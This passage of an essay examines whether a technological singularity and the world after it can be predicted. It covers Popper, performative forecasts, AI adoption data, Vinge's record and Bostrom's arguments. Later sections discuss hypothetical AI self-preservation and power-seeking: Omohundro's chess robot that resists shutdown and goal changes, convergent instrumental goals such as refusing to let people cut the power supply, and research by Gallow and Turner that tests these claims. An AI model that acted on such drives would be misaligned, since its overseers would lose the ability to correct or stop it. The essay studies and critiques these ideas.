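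*Popper and the Course of History*, an essay in Mises Wire, which is published by an institute for free-market economics, objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right about such questions, but he has not shown that the exam contains any.

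This objection defeats the claim to a strictly logical proof, but it does little to weaken the practical conclusion, because every past century produced important knowledge that nobody had anticipated, and the essay's author expects the same in future. Eerik Lagerspetz, who defends Popper against other critics, argues in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (2004) that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This is plausible, because anyone who expects knowledge to keep growing and changing society is already making a general claim about the course of history.

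Step 2 also does not fully support step 3, because people can know roughly what is coming without knowing how to make it. As Mises Wire points out, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. Some facts about the future also hardly depend on new discoveries. Almost everyone who will be 60 in 2050 was born by 1990, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well, unless a war or an unusual medical advance intervenes. Popper's argument therefore rules out a complete forecast of the future, but a forecaster could still be right about parts of it.

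According to McDonough, Popper accepted that economists can sometimes make conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. For example, they can predict that the price of coffee will rise if a frost destroys half of the crop and people want as much coffee as before, without knowing when the frost will happen.

Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is stable, repetitive, and isolated. Popper thought that historicists had mistaken this special case for the normal one, and that they confused laws with trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it, so a forecaster has to explain a trend before extending it.

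Faster discovery makes social effects even harder to forecast. Suppose that a forecast about some part of society holds until an unforeseen discovery upsets it, and that such discoveries happen at random, once every 20 years on average. The forecast then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If discovery speeds up tenfold, the average gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. The period over which the forecast has an even chance of lasting drops from about 14 years to 17 months. This calculation assumes that discoveries affect society as soon as people make them, which Vinge and some of his critics disagreed about.

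### Forecasts that change what they predict

Social forecasts can also change what they predict, unlike an astronomer's forecast of a planet's orbit. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that anyone who publishes an economic forecast with authority will cause economic activity that affects the result. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible, and he thought the difficulty applied to social events in general. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, gives examples of predictions that make the predicted outcome more likely and of predictions that make it less likely. If a website predicts that a user will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the user is more likely to watch it. If an app predicts a traffic jam and sends drivers another way, the jam may never form.

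Marx may have undermined his own forecast by publishing it, because his theory did not account for the effect of its own publication. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and change their practices to prevent a revolution.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic, because in principle a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for their reaction. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that her share of the vote is 80 per cent minus half of whatever share the leading poll predicts. She gets 50 per cent if the pollster predicts 60, and 55 if the pollster predicts 50, but a forecast of 53⅓ comes true even though everyone has read it. As long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast,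 at least one such forecast always exists.

When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no single accurate forecast to announce. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50 per cent or more. If the chance of a jam is 10 per cent when they avoid the road and 90 per cent when they don't, any number the app announces will be wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that a forecaster can get around this problem by choosing among forecasts at random. In a crude version, the app announces 49 per cent on a random half of days and 50 per cent on the rest. Jams then occur on half of all days, almost exactly matching the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such methods efficiently and make them pass whole collections of more demanding tests.

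He also shows that a forecast can pass these tests and still be worthless. Suppose that a bank's customers panic with exactly the probability that a trusted newspaper gives each week. If the newspaper always gives 50 per cent, there is a panic in half of all weeks and the forecast matches the record, but readers don't learn which weeks to worry about. If it always gives zero, there is never a panic and it is always right. The newspaper is therefore most accurate when its forecasts make the outcome most predictable, and in choosing a forecast it also chooses how often customers panic.

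The main difficulty in forecasting a singularity is that Perdomo's forecaster learns by trial, publishing predictions, seeing how people respond, and correcting the method. The remaining error generally falls with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. A hospital that predicts heart disease can learn from thousands of patients, but a society going through a transition to superhuman machines has only one case, and the way people react to forecasts may change during it.

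Governments meet the same problem when they use past data to choose policies. Economists call it the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Past records showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher, but a government that tolerates more inflation to create jobs gains them only temporarily. Workers and firms come to expect higher prices and put them into their wage demands and contracts, so the extra jobs disappear and the inflation stays. Lucas argued that a model can forecast well from quarter to quarter and still be useless for comparing policies, because a new policy changes the habits that the model treats as fixed.

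If machines keep changing what work is worth doing, people will revise their habits more often, and economists will have fewer observations of each set of habits before it changes. For example, a model of how students choose careers might need ten years of data, but if students change their minds every year about which careers will exist, the first nine years of data will mostly describe decisions that students no longer make.

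Technical forecasts affect their subject too, but they sometimes make it more regular. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recounts how chip makers turned his observation into a shared timetable, since each knew it would fall behind the others if it missed the schedule. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The firms wanted the forecast to come true and could work towards it together. Forecasts of mass unemployment or a shift in political power rarely have this steadying effect, because people who would lose from such changes have reason to prevent them.

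The review finds the same influence in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Optimistic forecasts can bring AGI sooner by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment and may provoke regulation. The review adds that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they can err in the same direction, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

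### How fast a capability reaches society

In 1998, Max More expected slower people and organisations to hold a superhuman machine back, and he summed up his view as "a Surge, not a Singularity." His precedent was computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity visibly improved, and it improved only when firms rebuilt their procedures around the machines. He also thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would speed up the world only slightly, but that millions of them might change it quickly.

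Vinge replied that he expected the transition to be "superfast", although he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. On the point about old organisations, he said that advanced regions had sometimes fallen behind in the past because they did not want to scrap expensive equipment. He thought that new technology would become so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested huge sums in the old kind, and that the owners of the old kind might regard this as a disaster. The change need not reach everyone at once. He imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block".

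They disagreed partly about how long a takeoff would last. In his 2003 notes to his original essay, Vinge wrote that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, or even more than a century. By 2005 he put a hard takeoff at under 100 hours, possibly "without obvious precursors". More's argument about organisations is strongest against takeoffs this short. No company could hire, train, buy and rebuild on a large scale in four days, so a hard takeoff would have to bypass human organisations. Vinge thought it could, and told Gregory Benford that transcendent beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people left behind.

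Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, restated More's side of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They separate inventing new methods from building products, from individuals and firms deciding to use those products, and from the slower changes in organisations and laws that make the use worthwhile. A laboratory can invent methods quickly without speeding up the other steps much.

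Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their main historical example of the delay between a new technology and its effects. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came almost 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool that American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but the tool missed two thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it.

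They also distinguish how many people use a technology from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but by one estimate only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours involved its help. The first figure counts somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as somebody who uses one all day at the office.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people often do not wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors, lawyers and programmers were already consulting chatbots at work, whether or not anyone had redesigned their workplaces. Electricity is also an imperfect precedent because a motor could not rearrange the factory or teach the workers, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of this itself. The companies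 that build AI also face few of the usual obstacles when they automate their own research, so capability could grow very quickly inside them while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

This last reply narrows the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about hospitals while their critics are right about AI companies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the next few years. So the delays that economists observe today are good evidence about today's tools, but they become less relevant as machines start to do the work of adoption as well.

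### What people have measured

Researchers have found fairly smooth trends in what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed people with the right skills on a range of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. It calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people took, that the model completed half of the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and faster in 2024. The best model tested had a time horizon of about an hour.

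The trend describes a narrow kind of achievement. The same model's horizon was only about 15 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Unlike most work, the tasks were clearly defined and a computer could mark them. Once a model can complete nearly all of the longest tasks, the researchers can no longer measure its horizon.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from dozens of tests into its Capabilities Index by estimating how difficult each test is and how able each model is. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different papers. The index allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if no single test suits both. But it does not measure how many jobs a model could do, or how many more it could do if its score rose by ten points.

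There is also reason to distrust the apparent smoothness of technical progress. Alexander Chislenko remarked in 1998 that people always watch whichever quantity is growing fastest, and forget that they were just as excited about another one before it slowed down. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Vinge agreed, but thought computing power deserved special attention because, unlike the others, it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

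Social measurements from the same years are much harder to fit together:

| What researchers measured | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | US Census Bureau's regular business survey | 3.7% in September 2023, about 9% in mid-2025 |
| Organisations that regularly use AI for at least one purpose | McKinsey's international survey, 2025 | 88% |
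| Organisations that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit | The same survey | 39% |
| Jobs of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI | Payroll records, late 2022 to mid-2025 | A 13% fall relative to less exposed work |
| Pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations | Danish records for 25,000 workers, to 2024 | No average effect larger than 1% |

In the same year, the Census Bureau put business use of AI at 9 per cent and McKinsey, a consultancy, put it at 88 per cent. The Census Bureau surveyed businesses of every size, including hairdressers and builders, and asked about recent use in production. McKinsey surveyed mostly managers in larger organisations and counted any regular use, so a company where only the marketing department used a chatbot counted as a user. Neither figure is wrong, but a forecast that "most firms will use AI" could be true on one measure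 and far off on the other.

The employment studies appear to conflict as well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages within the same firms. Employment fell by 13 per cent among the youngest workers but held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on the labour market, although chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time.

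Both results may be correct. An average over all ages can hide losses among beginners, and Danish employers may have behaved differently from American ones. The American fall may also have had other causes. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the period began. The American study allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but such a shock might still have hurt beginners in exposed jobs more than their colleagues. Economists may need years to settle this, and the technology will have changed by then.

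In software development, a large gain in capability can produce a much smaller gain in output. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to produce a program, and that planning, testing and talking to customers take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the program takes 73 per cent as long as before. A team can then release about 37 per cent more programs a year, but the number of people who want to use them may not grow as much.

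People are not good at noticing how a new technology affects even their own work. In a METR trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. They expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed they had been 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when the tools were allowed. The trial was small, and the tools have improved since. When METR tried to repeat it, many programmers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, so the comparison tended to leave out the tasks where AI helped most.

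### How Vinge's own predictions have fared

Vinge made both technical and social predictions in 1993, so his essay is a small test of which kind is easier to get right. His main prediction was that superhuman intelligence would arrive no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030. He was right about the early limit, and the later one is still open. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and in 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. By late 2026 machines far surpassed people at many particular tasks, but nobody had shown one that did so in practically every intellectual field. Vinge had also written that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. This prediction is harder to check, because only a later success could show that the means already existed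 by then.

His best technical prediction is less well known. In his 1998 replies, he said people could tell whether the singularity was coming by how programmers built software. If they kept designing every step themselves, he would bet on progress stalling, because very large systems would become impossible to manage. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems "in animal (or at least biological) terms". Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the present wave of AI. Its programmers had trained a network, loosely modelled on the brain, on a large number of pictures instead of writing rules for recognising a cat.

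Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhumanity. He thought people would very likely reach it more easily by amplifying human intelligence, through networks and close links between people and computers, than by building pure AI. So far the large advances have come from AI, although the hundreds of millions of people who consult it every week are arguably amplifying their own intelligence.

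His social predictions are harder to judge. He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", and he was right about the direction, since software now drafts contracts and writes programs. But he also thought productive work was becoming limited to an ever smaller elite. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled solved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced hardly gained. AI narrowed the gap between agents in that workplace, although in the American payroll data beginners seem to have lost out.

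Vinge also expected "true technological unemployment", and in 1998 he clarified that he meant lasting unemployment, not a shift of jobs from one industry to another. The studies from 2025 show at most a decline in employment for one age group in some occupations. Vinge gave no date, saying only that this unemployment would come as the singularity approached, so anyone who believes the singularity is still some way off can say the prediction has not failed.

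Finally, Vinge predicted that ideas would spread ever faster and that even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture, whereas by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the singularity has clearly become commonplace, as he said it would. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022. That fits his prediction, but they counted users of a free product, and there is no agreed measure of how fast an idea spreads.

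Of these predictions, the technical ones did modestly better, though there are too few to prove much. The clearer difference is that the predictions about work are harder to score, because one first has to decide whose work counts, over what period, and compared with what. One can check the prediction about biological methods just by looking at how engineers build their systems.

### What forecasters disagree about

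*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take a little over three years.

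This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, and it is also the forecasters' own assessment. Predictions about things like test scores, computing power and company revenue are the easiest to grade. The scenario's more dramatic claims, about who controls the machines and what governments do, concern later years, and one year of nearly accurate numbers is little evidence for them.

Other forecasters expect a far slower course. In 2026, experts and forecasting groups published median dates for when machines will match people at most intellectual work, ranging from before 2030 to around 2050. Part of this spread comes from how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better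 and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116.

The surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The researchers may have pictured something different when they read the word "occupation", perhaps a dentist or a judge with all the trust and responsibility that go with the job. The task forecast was also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier had put it at 2060, 13 years later.

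The published medians are decades apart, so many experts must be badly wrong about the date, and averaging their answers would not show which ones. The spread does not show that the date is unknowable in principle. If strong systems arrive in 2029, some forecasters will have predicted it correctly. But the forecasters with the earliest and latest dates have mostly seen the same test results. They disagree about how much those results will matter outside the test, and more test results cannot settle that.

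## What might still be predictable about a world run by superhuman minds

Forecasters disagree by decades about when superhuman machines will arrive, but someone who gets the date wrong could still be right about the world that follows. Several of Vinge's critics thought so in 1998, and philosophers have since developed their arguments. These critics based their predictions on the laws of physics and mathematics, the goals superhuman minds would have, the means useful for almost any goal, and competition among such minds. Yudkowsky argued at the time that the principles behind most predictions would no longer hold, but he later moved far from that position.

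### Limits that no intelligence can remove

In his contribution to the symposium, Michael Nielsen argued that predicting something only requires giving possible futures unequal probabilities. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but anyone who had followed the campaign could judge him the strong favourite. By this standard, people make useful predictions about superhuman minds whenever they can rule something out.

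Nielsen argued that some things are impossible for any physical system, including a superhuman mind. His first example was the speed of light. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, and physicists have no evidence that this can happen. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4¼ light years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take at least 8½ years, however clever the people or machines at each end.

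This limit has a social consequence. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 18½ hours to a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A conversation across the planet would seem about as slow to such minds as an exchange by overnight post, so they would have a reason to live close together. They might also think more slowly, or not care about the delay.

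Nielsen's second example was the ban on copying unknown quantum states, which two groups of researchers noticed in 1982. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be 0, 1 or a superposition of both. In an equal superposition, it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when someone measures it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a machine can copy any qubit. It turns a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s.
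2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's effect on a superposition follows from its effects on 0 and 1. It turns an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into an equal superposition of "both 0" and "both 1".
3. Two qubits in that state always agree when someone measures them.
4. Two real copies of the original would give independent results and disagree half of the time. The machine has therefore failed to copy it.

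The researchers needed only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can discover the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be, and that existing theories may imply further limits that nobody has noticed.

He took his last example from computer science. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and anyone can find its output by working through the gates one at a time. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the circuit is too large to write out, so the solver gets a short recipe for how the gates connect. If each gate has a label of 100 binary digits, the recipe can describe 2¹⁰⁰ gates, or about 10³⁰. A computer working through a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra digit in the labels would double the time. Theorists have proved that no ordinary algorithm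 can solve every case in time that grows only as some fixed power of the recipe's length.

Nielsen's claim that this proof also covers quantum computers is too strong. Most theorists expect quantum computers to fail as well, but nobody has proved it, even for ordinary computers that make random choices. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases. Many circuits have shortcuts, and a superhuman mind could often use an approximate answer or find a plan that avoids the problem.

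*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that foresight has limits too, because errors build up over time in a complicated environment. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a mind's measurements were a billion times more exact than ours, its errors would grow to the size of our initial errors after about 30 doublings, so it could forecast only about two months further ahead. We can therefore predict that even a superintelligence will be unable to forecast next year's weather accurately, unless it learns to control the weather.

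Vinge had suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable. In his reply to Nielsen, he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. But he had also told Gregory Benford that some barriers that seem immutable might only be human misconceptions. Nielsen's predictions depend on present physics being right about the limits they rely on. It seems fairly likely to be right about the speed of light, a limit that has survived more than a century of tests.

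The more serious weakness is that these limits rule out too few outcomes. The speed of light would constrain a democracy, a dictatorship and an Earth without people alike. Nielsen acknowledged this when asked whether people could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop. He said he was not sure, since such forecasts are difficult even for existing societies.

### Nielsen's three hypotheses

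Nielsen also tried to identify what someone has to believe in order to hold Vinge's strong claim. He listed three hypotheses:

- *Dominant AI.* Within a few decades, AI will take control of every area of life in which people care about being in charge.
- *Incomprehensibility.* If that happens, people cannot make predictions about what follows.
- *Defeatism.* New technology will make everything possible that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict anything.

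He thought it highly questionable that superhuman machines would dominate people, because great intelligence need not come with an interest in ruling. Richard Feynman, a brilliant physicist, never ran for president. Either people or bacteria could be called the dominant form of life on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and the two mostly need different things. If superhuman machines also occupied a niche that people do not use, much of human life might stay as predictable as before.

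Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that nobody dominates bacteria. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in human territory. The worry is reasonable, because people would be safe only if every powerful mind wanted to live elsewhere. People also kill bacteria whenever they disinfect a kitchen, even though they have no wish to dominate them.

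Of the three hypotheses, dominant AI and incomprehensibility together already imply that the future is unpredictable, so defeatism is best understood as a reason some people give for incomprehensibility. It is a poor reason, because even if everything physically possible became achievable, people would not know exactly what is possible and could learn more about it. They would also want to know which of those things a superhuman mind would choose to do, and they could not work that out from physics alone.

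### Values and tracks

Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that the missing information might be the values of the first superintelligences. His reasoning had four premises:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and can therefore influence what they value.
2. A superintelligence will keep its most basic values.
3. Its technology will be good enough to make the world conform to those values.
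4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people will hold when the first superintelligence is created.

A superhuman mind may have reason to keep the goals it already has. Bostrom gave the example of a mind that cares only about building park benches. If it considered becoming a mind that cares about poetry instead, it would judge the change by its present values and refuse, because the change would lead to fewer benches. Bostrom thought the idea that a clever enough being would rebel and adopt a nobler purpose was at most a generalisation about human psychology.

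Each plausible value then defines an *attractor*, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*, because once events are on a track they will continue to its end. For example, a superintelligence whose creators wanted as much pleasure as possible would, gradually or perhaps very quickly, arrange all the matter it could reach into structures that produce the most pleasure.

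This prediction covers far more than Nielsen's limits do, but people can use it only if they know the value. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might get values that nobody intended, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, he treated giving a machine the intended values as a hard and unsolved problem. It is hard with present methods because developers train a neural network until it behaves as they want on the examples they try, but they cannot read its goals from its billions of adjustable numbers.

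A forecaster cannot work out a machine's goals from its intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He considers both AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power, and agents that somebody could physically build. He argues only that such agents are possible, not that all goals are equally likely. A company that sells an AI assistant, for example, will presumably try to build one that helps its customers. Evidence about a machine's goals therefore has to come from how people made it and what it has done.

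Bostrom himself also recognised that even someone who knew the value might not know what the resulting world would be like, because it can be very hard to work out which physical arrangement scores highest. Finding the smallest square that can hold 17 squares with sides of length 1 is hard in the same way, although the goal is completely clear. A five-by-five grid has room to spare, but the best packing anyone has found, with a side of about 4.68, is less neat than many people would expect. Several of the small squares are tilted at odd angles, with irregular gaps between them, and nobody has proved that this packing is the best possible. Similarly, people who know that a superintelligence aims to maximise pleasure may still be able to predict very little about what it will build.

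How predictable the future is also depends on what a superintelligence values. If it wants every person to live as he or she chooses, its values do not determine one final state, because the world will depend on what billions of people decide, and they may keep changing their minds. The outcome is easiest to predict when only a single simple quantity matters and nobody else has a say, though many people would hope for a less predictable future.

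Several superintelligences with different values might also compromise, and the result could be one that none of them would have pursued alone. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a single superintelligence with no rivals and a simple, known value. Predicting the outcome would then be much like predicting that a far stronger chess player will win without knowing which moves they will make.

### Means that serve almost any goal

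A forecaster may be able to predict some of what a superhuman mind would do without knowing its ultimate goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. It would resist people who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while it was off. It would also have a reason to get more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Nobody would have to program these aims into it, since they would follow from the goal of playing well.

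Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with a wide range of final goals will have reasons to stay in existence, keep their goals, improve their thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources. These are called *convergent instrumental goals*. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, so it would have a reason to acquire more computers. One prediction that follows is that a superintelligence will not let people take away its power supply, whatever its final goal.

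Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine and have no other evidence about its makers. If the machine contained superconducting cables, the explorers could guess that the cables carried energy efficiently from one part to another, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. They might be more certain of the aliens' methods than of their purpose.

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, concludes that convergent goals make the behaviour of superintelligent machines "slightly more predictable". "Slightly" seems right, because we could predict that an AI will acquire resources without knowing whether it will buy them, invent substitutes or take them by force. Bostrom also warned that an agent may find ways of pursuing these goals that would never occur to people.

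He also listed exceptions. For an agent whose remaining task is simple, extra intelligence may not be worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain because it no longer needs to think as much. An agent might also deliberately change its own goals, for instance to become a partner that others can trust.

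### Is convergence real?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested Bostrom's argument with decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make. If Bostrom is right, she should usually make choices that help her survive and gain resources.

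A simple model shows why this might be so. Suppose Sia can switch herself off now, which leads to one outcome, or continue and later choose among three others. Her desires rank the four outcomes at random, so each has a one in four chance of being her favourite, and she will continue with probability ¾. With 99 later options, the probability would be 99 per cent. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for ideal agents that know exactly how their world works.

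But the result depends on the options that come later. Suppose instead that Sia has ten buttons, five of which destroy her and five of which leave her running, and that each button leads to one fixed outcome with no further choices. If her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer any of the buttons, so she survives half the time. In a draft of his paper, Gallow concluded that we should not expect better than even odds that Sia would promote her survival, her intelligence, new technology or her resources.

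One reader of the draft fairly objected that this did not follow, because none of the models included actions like those on Bostrom's list. If acquiring resources in a model does not let Sia do anything new, she has no reason to acquire them, whereas real resources are useful because they increase what their owner can do.

In the published version, Gallow does find that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. The bias towards later options is probably the most important of these results, because an agent that no longer exists has no later options. It is less certain that this bias favours acquiring resources, because an agent that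 seizes a neighbour's power stations may start a war and end up with fewer options.

Developers also try to give their systems particular goals, so real machines' desires will cluster around those goals instead of being random, as in Gallow's models. That could make dangerous behaviour either more or less likely than it is in the models.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that the leading answers do not support Bostrom's alarming conclusions. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it has much predictive value. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of two options gives it more power. For example, whether a machine has more power with a large bank balance or with a friend in government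 depends on its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since they have less need to trade one kind of power for another.

### Expansion through space

In 1998, Bostrom used convergent goals and physical limits to predict that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonisation, spreading in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The reasoning is that matter and energy help with almost any goal, most of both are far from Earth, and a machine able to copy itself could use the material at each star to build the next set of probes.

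If the wave expanded at half the speed of light, it would reach only the nearest stars in its first decade. After 1,000 years it would have a radius of 500 light years and contain roughly two million stars. Its volume grows with the cube of time, so after t years its annual growth rate is 3/t. At 1,000 years that is 0.3 per cent, about a tenth of the world economy's recent rate. An economy that had already used its matter as efficiently as possible could therefore not keep growing exponentially, however intelligent its managers were.

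Astronomers can also look for evidence of expansion by superintelligences. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave of expansion moving at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and nobody has found signs that such a wave ever reached us. If superintelligences normally expand, then either very few have ever existed nearby or they are too recent for us to have seen them. Vinge had suggested that alien civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. In his 1998 reply, Vinge allowed that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity does.

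The prediction fails if a superintelligence has a goal that it can achieve locally. One that wanted only to protect the Earth might send out a few probes to watch for danger and go no further. It might also avoid founding colonies because they could become a threat. An order to a colony 500 light years away would take at least 500 years to arrive, and by then the colony may have developed aims of its own. Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, mocked everyone's confidence by listing the disputed questions and flipping a coin to answer each one. One result, in the selection by Finney and colleagues, was that a superintelligence would not expand in all directions at just below light speed.

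### Selection among many minds

Hanson's preferred method, reasoning from selection, requires even less knowledge of what superhuman minds want. If minds copy themselves, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds leave more copies than others, those kinds will become common whatever anyone intended. Hal Finney suggested that this might be one of the simple conclusions people could safely draw about posthumans.

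Small differences in how fast minds reproduce add up over generations. Suppose one kind of mind starts as one in a million of the population and leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. It will make up half of the population after about 1,390 generations. That takes almost 35,000 years for human beings, at 25 years to a generation, but less than four years for software that copies itself once a day. Natural selection has been too slow to matter much within recorded history, but it could matter a great deal among minds that can copy themselves.

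Hanson applied this to uploads, most fully in his book *The Age of Em*. A person who lets others copy her upload may have millions of copies, so we can predict that most uploads will come from people who do not mind being copied, without knowing who they will be. In a 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation, Hanson used the same method for minds of any kind. If nothing can travel faster than light, the colonists at the frontier will be descendants of those who were best at reaching it. He tried to work out from this how long they would stay at each stop and how many ships they would send on.

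This method works only if many independent minds can reproduce without anyone's permission and conditions stay stable long enough for useful traits to spread. If new inventions change which traits are useful every few months, a trait may lose its advantage too soon. The method also predicts only that selection will favour minds that leave many copies under the existing rules, and these may be inventive, honest, ruthless or merely cheap to run.

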